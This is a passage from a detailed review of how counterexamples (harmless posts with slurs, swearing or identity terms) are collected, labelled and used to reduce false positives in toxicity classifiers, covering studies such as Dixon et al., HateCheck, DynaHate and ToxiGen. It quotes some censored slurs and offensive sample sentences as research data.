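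Selecting posts that one classifier gets wrong also makes comparisons between classifiers unfair. Suppose classifiers A and B each wrongly flag 300 of 1,000 harmless posts, and 150 of these posts are the same. If the collector keeps only A's 300 mistakes, A has a false positive rate of 100% on the new set and B has a rate of 50%, although they did equally well on the original 1,000 posts. The new set is also less useful for correcting B, because it lacks the 150 posts that only B gets wrong. Pooling the mistakes of several classifiers reduces the problem. For the test set, it is safer to use a random sample of the search results, chosen without the classifier.

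Using a classifier to assign labels can do more damage. Deng and colleagues trained one on 500 hand-labelled posts, then used it to score unlabelled posts and sorted them into bins by score. Annotators checked about 10% of each bin. If at least 90% of the predicted labels in the sample were right, the team added the whole bin to the training set with its predicted labels. Otherwise, annotators relabelled the bin. The team repeated this for six rounds.

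In an accepted bin of 1,000 high-scoring posts, roughly 100 could be harmless posts labelled "offensive", and these would be the posts the classifier had misjudged. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that unchecked posts add noise. That noise may be one reason the final classifier did so badly on posts against prejudice, though they did not test this.

For *SLAyiNG*, Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues (2025) searched film subtitles, Reddit and podcast transcripts for English queer slang. They got 197,958 examples, most of which used words like "mother" and "read" in their ordinary senses. OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini selected the likely slang, with an F1 of 0.78 against human labels, and human annotators judged 5,973 of its selections. The final collection has 3,405 harmless examples of more than 500 terms. However, slang that the model failed to recognise never reached the annotators, and other classifiers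 may well fail on those examples too.

### Judging the posts

Kurrek and colleagues sorted their comments into four categories according to how the writer used the slur:

- **Derogatory:** the slur expresses contempt for a person or group, as in "lol don't be a f*ggot".
- **Appropriative:** members of the targeted group use it for a purpose of their own, and it loses its derogatory force. This is the category for reclaimed slurs.
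- **Non-derogatory, non-appropriative:** the slur keeps its force, but the writer is quoting it, discussing it, objecting to it, recalling abuse or being sarcastic. One example is "tr*nny is a slur please don't use it".
- **Homonym:** the word has an unrelated meaning, such as "transmission".

One comment could plausibly fit three of these categories. In it, a trans skateboarder recalls asking friends whether they knew why it was so ironic that "i love skating tr*nny so much". Skaters use the word for a transition, the curved part of a ramp. The comment expresses no contempt, so it isn't derogatory. It looks like a homonym, but the joke works only if the reader also thinks of the slur. It could be appropriative, since a member of the targeted group is joking with the word, but the writer doesn't apply it to anyone.

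Kurrek and colleagues list this comment among the cases that confused their annotators. They placed comments *about* slurs in the non-derogatory, non-appropriative category, and by that reasoning this one belongs there. All three candidate categories are harmless, so the comment is a usable counterexample whichever is right.

A post can use a slur harmlessly and still be toxic in other ways. One comment in the non-derogatory category objects to the word "tr*nny" and then calls the other person "ignorant as hell". Perspective scored it 0.953, which Kurrek and colleagues count as a mistake, but a strict moderator might agree with the score. Conversely, the derogatory category includes self-deprecation, which many sites would allow. Anyone who uses these labels to train a toxicity classifier has to judge the whole comment as well.

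The same applies to the tweets that Pamungkas and colleagues collected, because they labelled each swear word separately. Of 1,511 swear words, 620 were abusive and 891 were not. Among the 1,296 that came from tweets with OLID's "offensive" label, 728 were not abusive, including the one in "I was definitely drunk as sh*t". But a tweet can contain both a harmless swear word and an abusive one, so only tweets without any abusive swear word are candidates for counterexamples. Even these could contain an insult that isn't on the list of swear words.

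Seeing a comment in context can reverse the judgment of whether it is derogatory. Kurrek and colleagues reexamined 100 comments labelled derogatory from a forum where trans people parody hostility towards them. After reading the full conversations and the writers' histories, they disagreed with 44 of the labels. They chose this forum because its satire is hard to recognise, so 44% is not an error rate for the whole corpus. The result still shows that some counterexamples were mislabelled as derogatory, and that members of the targeted group wrote many of them.

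Pamungkas and colleagues found that very short or garbled tweets caused most of their disagreements. Sometimes a single emoji determined how they read a tweet. They read "ur a f*cking dumbass fr" as friendly only because it included a face with tears of joy. This is a reason to keep emojis in posts for annotation, although Deng and colleagues removed them beforehand.

### How far annotators agree

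Two annotators can agree by chance, so researchers usually report a corrected figure such as Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Pamungkas and colleagues agreed on 85.7% of the swear words. If each annotator had called 41% of them abusive, the share in the final labels, chance agreement would be 51.6% and kappa about 0.70.

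| Corpus | Language | Size | Labels | Corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurrek and colleagues | English | 39,811 comments | 20,531 derogatory, 19,280 other | 0.60 |
| Pamungkas and colleagues | English | 1,511 swear words | 620 abusive, 891 not | 0.71 |
| Deng and colleagues | Chinese | 37,480 posts | 18,041 offensive, 19,439 not | 0.82 (test set) |
| Ferrando and colleagues | Italian | 1,811 posts | 346 reclaimed, 1,465 not | 0.60 |
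| Ferrando and colleagues | Spanish | 1,461 posts | 221 reclaimed, 1,240 not | 0.30 |
| Ferrando and colleagues | English | 1,711 posts | 147 reclaimed, 1,564 not | 0.16 |
| Veloso and colleagues | English | 3,405 examples | all harmless | 0.66 (volunteers against main annotator) |

The agreement figures are only roughly comparable, because the teams asked different questions and corrected for chance differently. Pamungkas, Basile and Patti (2022), in *Investigating the role of swear words in abusive language detection tasks*, later reported agreement of 0.652 for the same 1,511 swear words. They also added 1,066 swear words, 844 of which were not abusive, and the kappa for these additions was only 0.516.

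The labels for English reclaimed slurs may be unreliable, because agreement between annotators was low. Ferrando and colleagues had five people judge each post, tried to balance the groups by gender and LGBTQ+ identity, and used the majority label. One English post labelled "reclaimed" is by someone who uses "tr*nny" only when working on cars, which is not really reclamation. Posts labelled "not reclaimed" aren't necessarily toxic, since they include people recounting what somebody shouted at them. Some of the disagreement reflects real differences of opinion, and *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) reuses Kurrek's types of slur usage to study how attitudes differ within the communities concerned.

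### Keeping only the agreed posts

Dropping posts that annotators disagree on makes the labels more reliable, but most of the posts lost are harmless. Kurrek and colleagues kept all their comments and settled the disagreements themselves. Their figures show what would have remained if they had kept only comments that both annotators put in the same category.

| Final category | Comments | Annotators disagreed | Left if both had to agree |
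|---|---|---|---|
| Derogatory | 20,531 | 9% | 18,676 |
| Non-derogatory, non-appropriative | 16,729 | 35% | 10,814 |
| Homonym | 1,998 | 32% | 1,367 |
| Appropriative | 553 | 68% | 177 |

The collection would lose 36% of its harmless uses, including two thirds of the reclaimed slurs, and the derogatory share would rise from 52% to 60%. The remaining counterexamples would also be the easy ones. A less strict rule would keep any comment that both annotators put in a harmless category, even if they chose different ones. That rule might keep the skateboarder's joke.

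Veloso and colleagues left 121 uncertain posts out of their public collection and share them only on request. These posts might be harmful but seemed to come from members of the group concerned.

### Separating training posts from test posts

If copies of a post end up in both the training set and the test set, a classifier can get the test post right by memorising the label. Pamungkas and colleagues entered each tweet once for every swear word in it, so 154 tweets account for 345 of the 1,511 entries. In a random 80/20 split, the two entries for a tweet with two swear words have a 32% chance of being separated (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). All entries for a tweet should therefore go in the same set, as should retweets and copies of the same joke or song lyrics. Deng and colleagues removed duplicates before annotation. Kurrek and colleagues allowed at most five comments per author, which limits the influence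 of any one person's style.

The trigger word itself can also reveal a post's label. In the tweets that Pamungkas and colleagues labelled, 81% of the uses of "damn" were harmless, compared with 37% of the uses of "b*tch". A classifier can learn these rates and ignore the rest of the tweet. In their 2022 experiments, a logistic regression model reached an F1 of 0.68 at separating abusive from harmless swearing. Removing the information about which swear word was being classified lowered the F1 to 0.56, a larger drop than for any other group of features.

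Collectors can test whether a classifier has learned anything from context by keeping some trigger words out of the training set. With Kurrek's corpus, for example, they could train on two of the slurs and test on the third. This test is hard, especially if the third slur is "tr*nny", because the classifier would then have seen almost no comments in which a slur has an unrelated meaning. It also differs from ordinary use, where most trigger words are familiar. A second test set with new posts but familiar words gives a better estimate of how often the classifier will be wrong on a real site, at least until the slang changes.

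## What added counterexamples change, and how far they reduce false positives

Collecting counterexamples is slow, so it matters how many a classifier needs. The one-word model of Founta's tweets gives a first answer. In that model, a slur or swear word adds a weight of 3.96 to the logarithm of the odds that a post is toxic. If the training data has n normal posts with a keyword, the weight is

w = ln(26,428 / n) + 2.39

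where 26,428 is the number of toxic posts with a keyword. Doubling n therefore lowers the weight by only ln 2, or 0.69.

| Counterexamples added | Normal posts with a keyword | Weight | Predicted probability for a post with a keyword |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,517 | 3.96 | 83% |
| 5,517 | 11,034 | 3.27 | 71% |
| 20,912 | 26,429 | 2.39 | just under 50% |
| about 284,000 | about 290,000 | 0 | 8% |

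The first row uses the counts that Yin and Zubiaga published. The other rows are arithmetic on those counts, not experimental results.

Removing the weight on keywords would take nearly three times as many normal tweets containing a keyword as there are tweets in Founta's whole dataset. Only 5.5% of the tweets in that dataset are of this kind, so at that rate people would have to label more than five million tweets to find enough.

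Adding counterexamples wouldn't be worth the effort for a model that only detects whether a post contains a keyword, because it can reduce false positives only by missing more toxic posts. At a threshold of 0.5, the model flags every post with a keyword until the 20,912th counterexample is added. After that it flags nothing, and the share of toxic posts it catches drops from 82% to zero.

A model that reads context can learn when to disregard the keyword, which may take far fewer posts than lowering the keyword's overall weight. In a hypothetical example, 20 of the training tweets contain "f*cking awesome" and annotators labelled 12 of them toxic. A model with a separate input for the phrase would give such tweets a 60% probability of being toxic. Adding 50 harmless tweets with the phrase would lower that to 17%, while the keyword's overall weight would fall by less than 0.01. So for profanity,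 the realistic aim is to teach the classifier which contexts are harmless, and the correlation between swearing and toxicity will mostly remain.

Identity terms are rarer, so balancing them is feasible. Let N be the number of comments in a dataset, and let f(toxic) and f(all) be the shares of toxic comments and of all comments that contain a term. For the term to be no more toxic than the dataset as a whole, N × f(toxic) comments would have to contain it. N × f(all) already do, so the number of harmless comments to add is

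N × (f(toxic) − f(all))

For the 127,820 Wikipedia comments that Dixon and colleagues used for training, this gives 127,820 × (3% − 0.5%), or about 3,200 counterexamples, for "gay". "Homosexual" needs about 770 and "queer" about 310. The nine terms in their table that are overrepresented among toxic comments need about 4,900 together. Founta's keywords would still need about 50,000 by the same standard, which is less strict than requiring a weight of zero.

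### Passages from Wikipedia articles

Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 texts, close to that estimate. They took them from Wikipedia articles because harmless comments with these terms were too rare. They assumed that published articles were non-toxic, so they needed hardly any labelling. To test the assumption, they had people check 1,000 passages, and 99.5% were non-toxic.

They also matched the passages by length, because the imbalance was largest among short comments. If they had added only long passages, "gay" would have looked balanced overall but would still have been a strong sign of toxicity in short comments. They therefore grouped the comments by length and, for each affected term, added enough passages to bring the toxic share in each group into line with the whole dataset.

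An improvement could have come just from more data or more encyclopedic prose. To control for this, the team trained a third classifier with 4,620 randomly chosen passages from Wikipedia articles. They trained each version ten times.

| Measure | Original data | With random passages | With matched passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC on held-out comments | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.959 |
| AUC on template sentences | 0.952 | 0.946 | 0.960 |
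| Equality difference for false positives | 74.13 | 77.72 | 52.94 |
| Equality difference for false negatives | 36.73 | 36.91 | 30.73 |

Adding the matched passages reduced the false positive equality difference by 29%, while adding the random ones slightly increased it. This measure sums the gaps between each term's false positive rate and the overall rate. With about 50 terms, a single run can't score above about 50, so the published totals, which are higher, seem to pool the ten runs. If so, the average gap fell from about 15 percentage points to about 11.

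The improvement is real but modest, and it concerns the spread of false positive rates across terms, so it doesn't show how far the overall rate fell. Similarly, the lower false negative equality difference means that missed toxicity became more even across terms, but it may not have become rarer. The nearly unchanged AUC on 31,866 held-out comments suggests that the classifier kept most of its general ability to recognise toxic comments.

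The test sentences, such as "I am a [identity] person, ask me anything", were very different from the added encyclopedia passages, so what the classifier learned carried over to another style. But the 77,000 test sentences were built from only about 1,540 templates by swapping in different terms, so the sample is effectively smaller than it looks. The experiment also did not separately test the classifier on real harmless comments containing identity terms.

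### Two versions of Perspective

Jigsaw used the same remedy in Perspective. Borkan and colleagues compared the first version, TOXICITY@1, with a later one, TOXICITY@6. The table gives two measures for the template sentences. BPSN AUC is the probability that a toxic sentence without the term scores higher than a harmless sentence with it. The last two columns, calculated from the published equality gaps, show how often a harmless sentence with the term scored higher than a harmless sentence without it. If the term had no effect, this would be 50%.

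| Term | BPSN AUC, version 1 | BPSN AUC, version 6 | Outscored other harmless sentences, version 1 | Outscored other harmless sentences, version 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.43 | 0.91 | 100% | 95% |
| gay | 0.57 | 0.84 | 98% | 97% |
| lesbian | 0.67 | 0.98 | 97% | 91% |
| transgender | 0.93 | 0.99 | 91% | 82% |
| queer | 0.99 | 0.98 | 78% | 88% |
| black | 0.99 | 1.00 | 76% | 82% |

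The most serious errors became much rarer. For "homosexual", the share of pairs in which the harmless sentence outscored the toxic one fell from 57% to 9%. But "gay" still raised the score of almost every harmless sentence, and the upward shift for "queer" and "black" grew. The update would have helped sites with a high threshold a lot, but might have made little noticeable difference to those with a low one. In both versions, toxic sentences with these terms almost never scored below harmless sentences without them, so there is no sign that the update made Perspective miss more attacks on these groups.

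The improvement was smaller on real comments. Version 6 did better for most groups on comments under 100 characters, where Jigsaw had added most of its new data. Scores for comments about Black and Asian people did not improve, and Jigsaw had added no harmless examples for either group. Results changed little across comments of all lengths, partly because longer comments had less of this bias to begin with. Borkan and colleagues say the added examples may also not have reduced the bias in longer comments.

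Sample sizes vary widely by group. The full collection has about 7,900 non-toxic comments that refer to homosexual people, but the results for short comments include any group with more than 100 such short comments. The comparison also has no control like Dixon's random passages, so other changes between the two versions may explain some of the difference.

Detectors were still wrongly flagging harmless texts about gay people in 2026. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) tested hate speech detectors on texts written by language models. Among those about gay people, Perspective correctly flagged 87 as hate speech and wrongly flagged 508, so 85% of its flags in this group were wrong. One of the wrongly flagged texts begins "Gay people are awesome". The counts don't give a false positive rate, which also depends on how many harmless texts passed. All but one of the detectors had similar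 trouble with this group, though the original study with this benchmark had not found the pattern.

### Balancing that adds toxic posts

Dixon and colleagues added only harmless text. Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti (2019), in *Reading Between the Demographic Lines*, also tried to balance their data, but their classifiers then flagged more harmless comments. They wrote template comments, had a neural network paraphrase them, and mixed the results with real forum comments. One paraphrase was "I'm black and I think this problem is significant to me." They drew 50,000 comments from this pool for each of four categories: toxic or non-toxic, with or without a mention of an identity.

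In Reichert and colleagues' best classifier, the false positive rate rose from 3% to 11% for comments that mention an identity and from 1% to 6% for other comments. The researchers see a reduction in bias, because the rate for comments that mention an identity is now less than twice the rate for other comments instead of three times as high. But the gap between the two rates grew from 2 to 5 percentage points, and the classifier would flag more of the harmless comments that mention an identity than before.

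The classifier learned to predict toxicity much more often because half of the balanced set was toxic, compared with about 8% of the original comments. The original data also had more than 50,000 non-toxic comments that mention an identity. Balancing reduced that number, so the classifier had fewer counterexamples even with the new templates.

The classifier's published false negative rate for comments mentioning an identity fell from 8% to 5%. These percentages can't be shares of the toxic comments, because a classifier that missed only 8% of those and wrongly flagged 3% of the others would have an AUC of at least 0.89, and the reported figure is 0.76. If they are shares of all comments mentioning an identity, the classifier went from missing about half of the toxic ones to missing about a third.

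These results come from 180,487 ordinary forum comments, most of which did not resemble the templates. Reichert and colleagues also tested the rebalanced classifier on 1,984 tweets by members of the US House of Representatives that mentioned an identity, and assumed that none were toxic. The classifier flagged 6.9% of them, and Perspective flagged 10.3%. They give no figure for the same classifier before rebalancing, so the comparison doesn't show that rebalancing helped. The tweets that only their classifier flagged included good wishes for Ramadan and a message for Transgender Day of Visibility. They suspect that the examples they added, which were paraphrased from a few templates, did not cover enough different positive contexts.

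### Minimally edited pairs

Researchers can also make counterexamples by editing toxic posts just enough to make them non-toxic. They then add the original and edited versions to the training data as pairs, hoping the classifier will learn from the differences and ignore what the two versions have in common.

What a classifier learns from a pair of sentences depends on which word differs between them. Replacing "terrible" with "excellent" in the sexist sentence "Women are terrible drivers" gives a counterexample, a harmless sentence that still contains "women". Training on many such pairs weakens the link between "women" and sexism, because the word appears equally often under both labels. Replacing "women" with "teenagers" also removes the sexism, but many pairs of this kind strengthen the link, because "women" is the only difference between the two versions and appears only under the sexist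 label.

In *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022) trained BERT with and without posts edited by crowd workers or experts. When edits were included, they made up about half of the hate speech training data, with some turning hateful posts harmless and others turning harmless posts hateful. They made up a quarter of the sexism training data, and all of them were non-sexist. The first two rows below show results on posts from other datasets that contain identity terms or gendered words. The last two show results on HateCheck.

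| Test | Harmless posts | Toxic posts | False positive rate, without and with edits | Toxic posts missed, without and with edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, real posts | 865 | 625 | 36% → 43% | 44% → 24% |
| Sexism, real posts | 1,046 | 1,178 | 16% → 37% | 64% → 33% |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | 1,165 | 2,563 | 24% → 8% | 35% → 13% |
| Sexism, HateCheck | 136 | 373 | 32% → 49% | 57% → 41% |

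On the real posts, the edits made the classifiers flag more harmless posts as well as more harmful ones, so they did not reduce false positives. The sexism classifier wrongly flagged about 220 more harmless posts but caught about 365 more sexist ones. Its overall performance improved, and a site that cares mainly about catching sexism might accept the extra false positives. A higher threshold might clear some of the harmless posts and keep part of the gain, but we can't tell from rates at a single threshold.

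The result for sexism is surprising because all the added posts were harmless. Sen and colleagues blame edits to identity terms and gendered words, which they say teach a classifier to rely on those words. In a further experiment, they limited the edits to 20% of the data and separated them by type. On HateCheck, edits to identity terms or gendered words produced the highest false positive rates for both tasks. The contrast was weaker elsewhere. On sexism posts from the same source as the training data, BERT's false positive rate was 29% with edits to gendered words and 27% with other edits, a difference of about eight posts. The sexism result may also be partly due to the edits replacing ordinary non-sexist posts, whose share of the training data fell from 56% to 25%.

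The hate speech classifier's improvement on HateCheck fits the same explanation. About 55% of the hate speech edits changed words that express feeling, and many of the sentences the classifier newly got right were like "I absolutely adore Muslims." The false positive rate fell by two thirds on HateCheck, whose sentences look a lot like the product of such edits, but it rose on the real posts, which did not resemble them. Testing only on HateCheck would have missed that rise.

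### Counterexamples written by language models

Language models can produce far more edited pairs than people can. In *People Make Better Edits*, Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023) compared human edits with those of ChatGPT and two older or smaller models, Flan-T5 and Polyjuice. They trained classifiers on each kind of edit and tested them on several other datasets. The hate speech datasets had between 3,000 and about 34,000 posts each. Human edits helped most, and ChatGPT's helped almost as much. For sexism, a mixture of human and machine edits worked best.

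The main problem was that the machine edits often did not change the correct label. Polyjuice turned "I do not like female engineering teachers" into "I do not like female managers teachers", which is ungrammatical and as sexist as the original. The researchers did not check the labels because they wanted to see how a fully automatic procedure would perform. Such sentences therefore entered the training data as non-sexist, which teaches a classifier to overlook toxicity. The researchers recommend having people check the edits, although this gives up some of the savings from automation. They also measured success with an average F1 score, which doesn't separate false positives from missed toxicity.

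Bauer, Kaushal and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection*, used language models to swap one group term for another in 2,649 Dutch posts, keeping each post's original label. If "Moroccan" appears mostly in hateful posts and "Belgian" mostly in harmless ones, swapping the terms in both directions evens out the difference. The swaps produced 15,175 new posts when the models generated the replacement terms freely and 21,562 when they were limited to a list.

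On ordinary Dutch posts, the share of acceptable posts that the classifier put in a worse category fell from 28% to 17% with the first set and to 19% with the second. But the share of offensive posts it failed to label as offensive rose from 9% to 19% with the first and 20% with the second. The 2,858 posts in the dataset's evaluation set resemble the new training posts because both come from the same collection.

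Bauer and colleagues also tested the classifiers on short template sentences that did not resemble the added posts, measuring how much the prediction changed when one group term replaced another. Predictions became more consistent for harmless sentences such as "hug [identity term]", where the average change fell from 0.36 to 0.011 with the first set of added posts and to 0.001 with the second. They became less consistent for toxic sentences such as "destroy [identity term]", where the average change rose from 0.11 to 0.26 with the first set and to 0.32 with the second. Bauer and colleagues suggest that unrealistic edits may have added noise. In one such edit, a model changed the Dutch idiom for blackening someone's name into "making someone white".

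The test's 2,890 sentences come from only 17 harmless phrases and 17 toxic ones, each repeated with 85 different terms. A classifier that labelled every short sentence harmless would also get a perfect score on the harmless half, so the near-zero differences are less impressive than they look. No control classifier received the same amount of extra training without swapped terms. Simpler methods that replaced terms without asking a language model to rewrite the post did at least as well on most measures, though one of them produced many more posts.

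Developers who add toxic text written by language models alongside counterexamples also risk strengthening the link between swear words and toxicity that the counterexamples are meant to weaken. *Lessons learned from generation of toxic texts with LLMs* (2025) found that Qwen3-32B used "f*cking" more than 15,000 times in the toxic texts it wrote, over twice the count of the most common toxic word in the human-written data. The study trained models to rewrite toxic text politely, not to detect it, but those trained on machine-written examples did consistently worse than those trained on human-written ones.

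Adding more generated text doesn't always help. *PSK@EEUCA 2026* (2026) used a language model to paraphrase gaming chat messages from the rarer toxic categories to help train a toxicity classifier. The classifier performed best when the paraphrases made up 5% of the training data, or 1,921 messages. At 7% to 10%, it began to learn the paraphrases' quirks. The paraphrased messages were toxic, so the 5% figure doesn't show how many counterexamples to add, but a classifier could also learn the quirks of generated counterexamples.

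### Training on the test sentences

HateCheck's harmless sentences are convenient training data because they are already written and carefully checked. In *Checking HateCheck*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022) examined how further training on HateCheck changes BERT classifiers already trained on the Davidson or Founta tweets.

They kept different parts of HateCheck out of training to see how far the improvement would extend to examples the model hadn't trained on. HateCheck's 29 tests fall into 11 classes. The negation class, for example, has one test with hateful sentences such as "[identity] lives do not matter" and one with harmless sentences such as "No [identity] deserves to die."

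| Kept out of training | Accuracy on the part kept out |
|---|---|
| One social group | Rose significantly, with the larger gain |
| One test | Rose significantly |
| One whole class of tests | Did not improve |

The classifiers did well on new groups because HateCheck uses the same templates for every group, so only the identity term was unfamiliar. They could also handle a new test if training included a related one from the same class, but training did not help when the whole class was missing. A developer who trains a classifier on denouncements of hate therefore can't expect it to get better at recognising harmless swearing.

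After the extra training, the classifiers did significantly worse on ordinary tweets. Some of the errors can be traced to the added sentences. All 760 of HateCheck's sentences with unusual spelling are hateful, including 173 with spaces between letters, such as "k i l l". When a tweet asked for a scholarship in spaced-out letters, the classifier's estimate of the probability that it was harmless fell from 98% to 1%. Training on sentences meant to expose an existing shortcut had taught the classifier to treat unusual spelling as a sign of hate. Adding harmless sentences with the same odd spellings might have prevented this error.

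The classifier began to miss at least some toxic posts. Its estimated probability that one tweet using a homophobic slur as an insult was hateful fell from 98% to 0.2%. But Luz de Araujo and Roth measured the decline in performance with an F1 score averaged over the two classes, which doesn't show how much of the decline came from false positives. The held-out tenth of the Davidson dataset also contains only about 140 hateful tweets, compared with about 500 in Founta's, so a few dozen changed predictions can noticeably shift its score.

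Much of the damage may have occurred because the classifiers saw only HateCheck's sentences in the second stage of training. In a follow-up, *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023) mixed test sentences with ordinary data, which limited the losses on ordinary data and improved results on kinds of test that the models had not seen. The follow-up covered sentiment, paraphrases and reading comprehension, not hate speech. But Dixon and colleagues had also mixed their Wikipedia passages with the original comments, and their classifier lost almost no accuracy on ordinary comments.

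## Writing new examples against a working classifier

Training on a fixed set of test sentences corrects only the kinds of mistake that the set covers. In dynamic adversarial data collection, people instead keep writing new examples against the current version of the classifier. They type texts into it, see its labels at once, and look for texts that it gets wrong. Other people check the labels, the developers retrain the classifier with the new texts, and the writers start again on the new version.

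Harmless sentences about being gay are rare on Wikipedia's discussion pages, so a search of existing posts finds few of them, but writers can produce as many as are needed. Writers also know what they meant, whereas someone annotating a stranger's post has to guess. The drawback is that nobody posted these texts, so how often they contain swearing or sarcasm depends on which texts the classifier gets wrong and what occurs to the writers.

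The cycle produces counterexamples only if people write harmless posts that the classifier flags. If they write toxic posts that the classifier misses, most of those posts will contain no trigger words.

### Toxic messages without swear words

In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) collected only toxic texts in this way. They trained BERT on Wikipedia comments and asked crowd workers to write messages that the model would mark as safe but that the workers would find unacceptable in a friendly chat with a new online acquaintance. Workers could earn five points, with two attempts at each. Half of the time, they also received a topic, such as bowling or Gouda cheese.

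The team ran three rounds and collected 1,000 messages in each. From the second round on, a message had to get past both the original classifier and the latest one. Workers scored 4.56 points out of 5 on average in the first round and 1.6 in the third. For comparison, the team also collected 3,000 offensive messages that didn't have to get past a classifier.

Words from a list of obscenities appeared in 18.2% of the messages written without a classifier, 2.6% of those from the first adversarial round, 1.5% from the second and 1.2% from the third. Workers instead used negation, figures of speech such as "snakes hiding in the grass", and remarks that are offensive only to someone who knows the background.

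The table compares the original classifier with two retrained versions, one that learned from the ordinary messages and one from the adversarial ones.

| Measure | Original | Retrained on ordinary messages | Retrained on adversarial messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1, adversarial messages | 0 | 41.8% | 67.6% |
| F1, ordinary messages | 68.1% | 88.0% | 83.7% |
| F1, Wikipedia comments | 83.4% | 82.1% | 78.0% |
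| Precision, Wikipedia comments | 85.3% | 82.2% | 71.4% |
| Recall, Wikipedia comments | 81.5% | 82.0% | 86.1% |

The original classifier scored zero by design, since every offensive message in the adversarial test set had already fooled it. Adversarial training made the classifier much harder to fool but also caused more false positives. For every 1,000 toxic comments in the Wikipedia test set, the original classifier wrongly flagged about 140 harmless ones. The version retrained on ordinary messages flagged about 180, and the version retrained on adversarial messages about 345. Some of the increase may come from the threshold, which Dinan and colleagues tuned for the adversarial messages.

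Toxic texts without swear words also weaken the shortcut, but they do so by raising the scores of posts without swear words. In the one-word model of Founta's tweets, doubling the 5,687 toxic posts without a keyword lowers the keyword's weight from 3.96 to 3.27, exactly as much as doubling the counterexamples would. But the predicted probability of toxicity stays at 83% for posts with a keyword, including "This is f*cking awesome", while it rises from 8% to 15% for all other posts.

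Dinan and colleagues added nine safe messages for every offensive one, which should have limited how much the scores of other posts rose. The safe messages were ordinary chit-chat that two workers had approved, and nobody had written them to be hard to classify. The classifier therefore learned from subtle insults without seeing harmless messages that resembled them.

In a further round, workers wrote 3,000 offensive replies to short conversations, and fooling the classifier became easier again. One worker replied to someone who enjoys reading with "reading the menu doesnt count". A version of BERT given the conversation as well as the reply reached an F1 of 66.4% on such replies, compared with 59.0% for a version given only the reply.

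### DynaHate: writing harmless texts as well

In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) had twenty trained annotators write both hateful and harmless texts, over four rounds, to try to fool a classifier. The resulting dataset, known as DynaHate, has 41,255 entries, of which 18,993 (46%) are not hateful. The classifier was RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, and its first version was trained on 468,928 entries from 11 existing datasets, including Davidson's and Founta's.

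In the first round, the annotators relied on their own ideas. In the second, they received a list of known weaknesses, 12 of which involved harmless texts. Those 12 included harmless swearing, replies that quote hate in order to reject it, and identity terms used in another sense, as in "the black cat down the road really ruins the neighbourhood". In the third and fourth rounds, they drew inspiration from real hate sites but had to change what they found. In the fourth round, each annotator also focused on one group and looked for difficult harmless texts about it, such as neutral discussions.

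From the second round on, half of the entries were minimal edits of the other half, made to reverse the label. An annotator could replace "black people" with "the local council", or negate an attack to get "Muslims are not a threat to the UK". Sen and colleagues' findings suggest that the first kind of edit would strengthen the classifier's reliance on identity terms and the second would weaken it. Vidgen and colleagues did not compare the two kinds.

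| Round | Entries | Not hateful | Non-hateful entries wrongly flagged | Hateful entries missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11,157 | 3,960 | 64.6% | 49.2% |
| 2 | 9,996 | 4,986 | 38.9% | 29.7% |
| 3 | 9,950 | 4,971 | 20.5% | 35.1% |
| 4 | 10,152 | 5,076 | 23.7% | 31.7% |

The classifier became harder to fool, especially with harmless texts. (The two percentages for rounds 1 and 4 are swapped in the paper's text, but only the order shown here fits the published totals.) The drop after the first round may overstate the improvement, because annotators wrote the paired edits without seeing the classifier's output. But annotators were also getting better at fooling the classifier, which would hide some of the improvement.

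Testing every version on the same entries gives a fairer comparison. The table shows F1 scores, averaged over the hateful and non-hateful classes, on test entries from each round.

| Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing datasets | 44.8 | 54.4 | 66.1 | 60.9 |
| Plus round 1 | 90.2 | 66.1 | 62.9 | 60.9 |
| Plus rounds 1 and 2 | 91.4 | 77.1 | 77.0 | 74.8 |
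| Plus rounds 1 to 3 | 92.0 | 78.0 | 75.9 | 76.0 |

Training on the first round's entries did not improve performance on the third and fourth rounds. The second round's entries brought most of the improvement on those rounds, and the third round's entries added about one point on the fourth. The second round introduced both the list of weaknesses and the paired edits, and the team repeated its entries a hundred times in the training data. It is therefore hard to say which of these helped. In a separate comparison without repetition, adding the fourth round's training entries did not raise the score on its test entries (73.9 before, 72.9 after).

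These F1 scores combine false positives and missed hate, but HateCheck tests hateful and harmless sentences separately. The first version of the classifier labelled 60% of all HateCheck sentences correctly. After training on the first round's entries, it labelled about 84% correctly, but it did worse than before on the harmless sentences. It got 91% of the hateful sentences right but only 67% of the harmless ones, wrongly flagging about 380 out of 1,165. A likely reason is that 65% of the first round's entries were hateful.

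The last version, a small model from early 2021, classified 95% of the hateful sentences and 93% of the harmless ones correctly. When Röttger and colleagues tested earlier classifiers, Perspective and the BERT classifier trained on Founta each got 48% of the harmless sentences right, and the BERT classifier trained on Davidson got 36%. The last version's overall accuracy of 95% matched that of the weakest language model Wang and Song tested in 2026.

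This is the best result in this area for writing counterexamples, but there are three reasons for caution. First, the list of weaknesses in the second round closely resembles HateCheck's tests, and two researchers worked on both projects. Second, Vidgen and colleagues found 21 entries that matched HateCheck sentences apart from capitals and punctuation. Third, they give no scores for the individual harmless tests. An error rate of 7% is about 80 sentences, so the classifier could have got nearly all of HateCheck's 81 sentences with reclaimed slurs wrong.

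The third reason is that DynaHate's labels cover only hate speech, so its non-hateful entries include personal abuse such as "you are a complete joke and no-one respects you, loser". A developer who added these entries to a toxicity dataset as non-toxic examples would teach the classifier to treat insults as harmless.

### ToxiGen: leaving the writing to a language model

DynaHate took twenty people about four months. *TOXIGEN* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) used GPT-3, an older OpenAI language model, to write 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, about half of them harmless and half toxic. To get a harmless statement, the researchers gave GPT-3 a handful of harmless sentences about a group, and it added another in the same style. They used toxic examples to get toxic statements.

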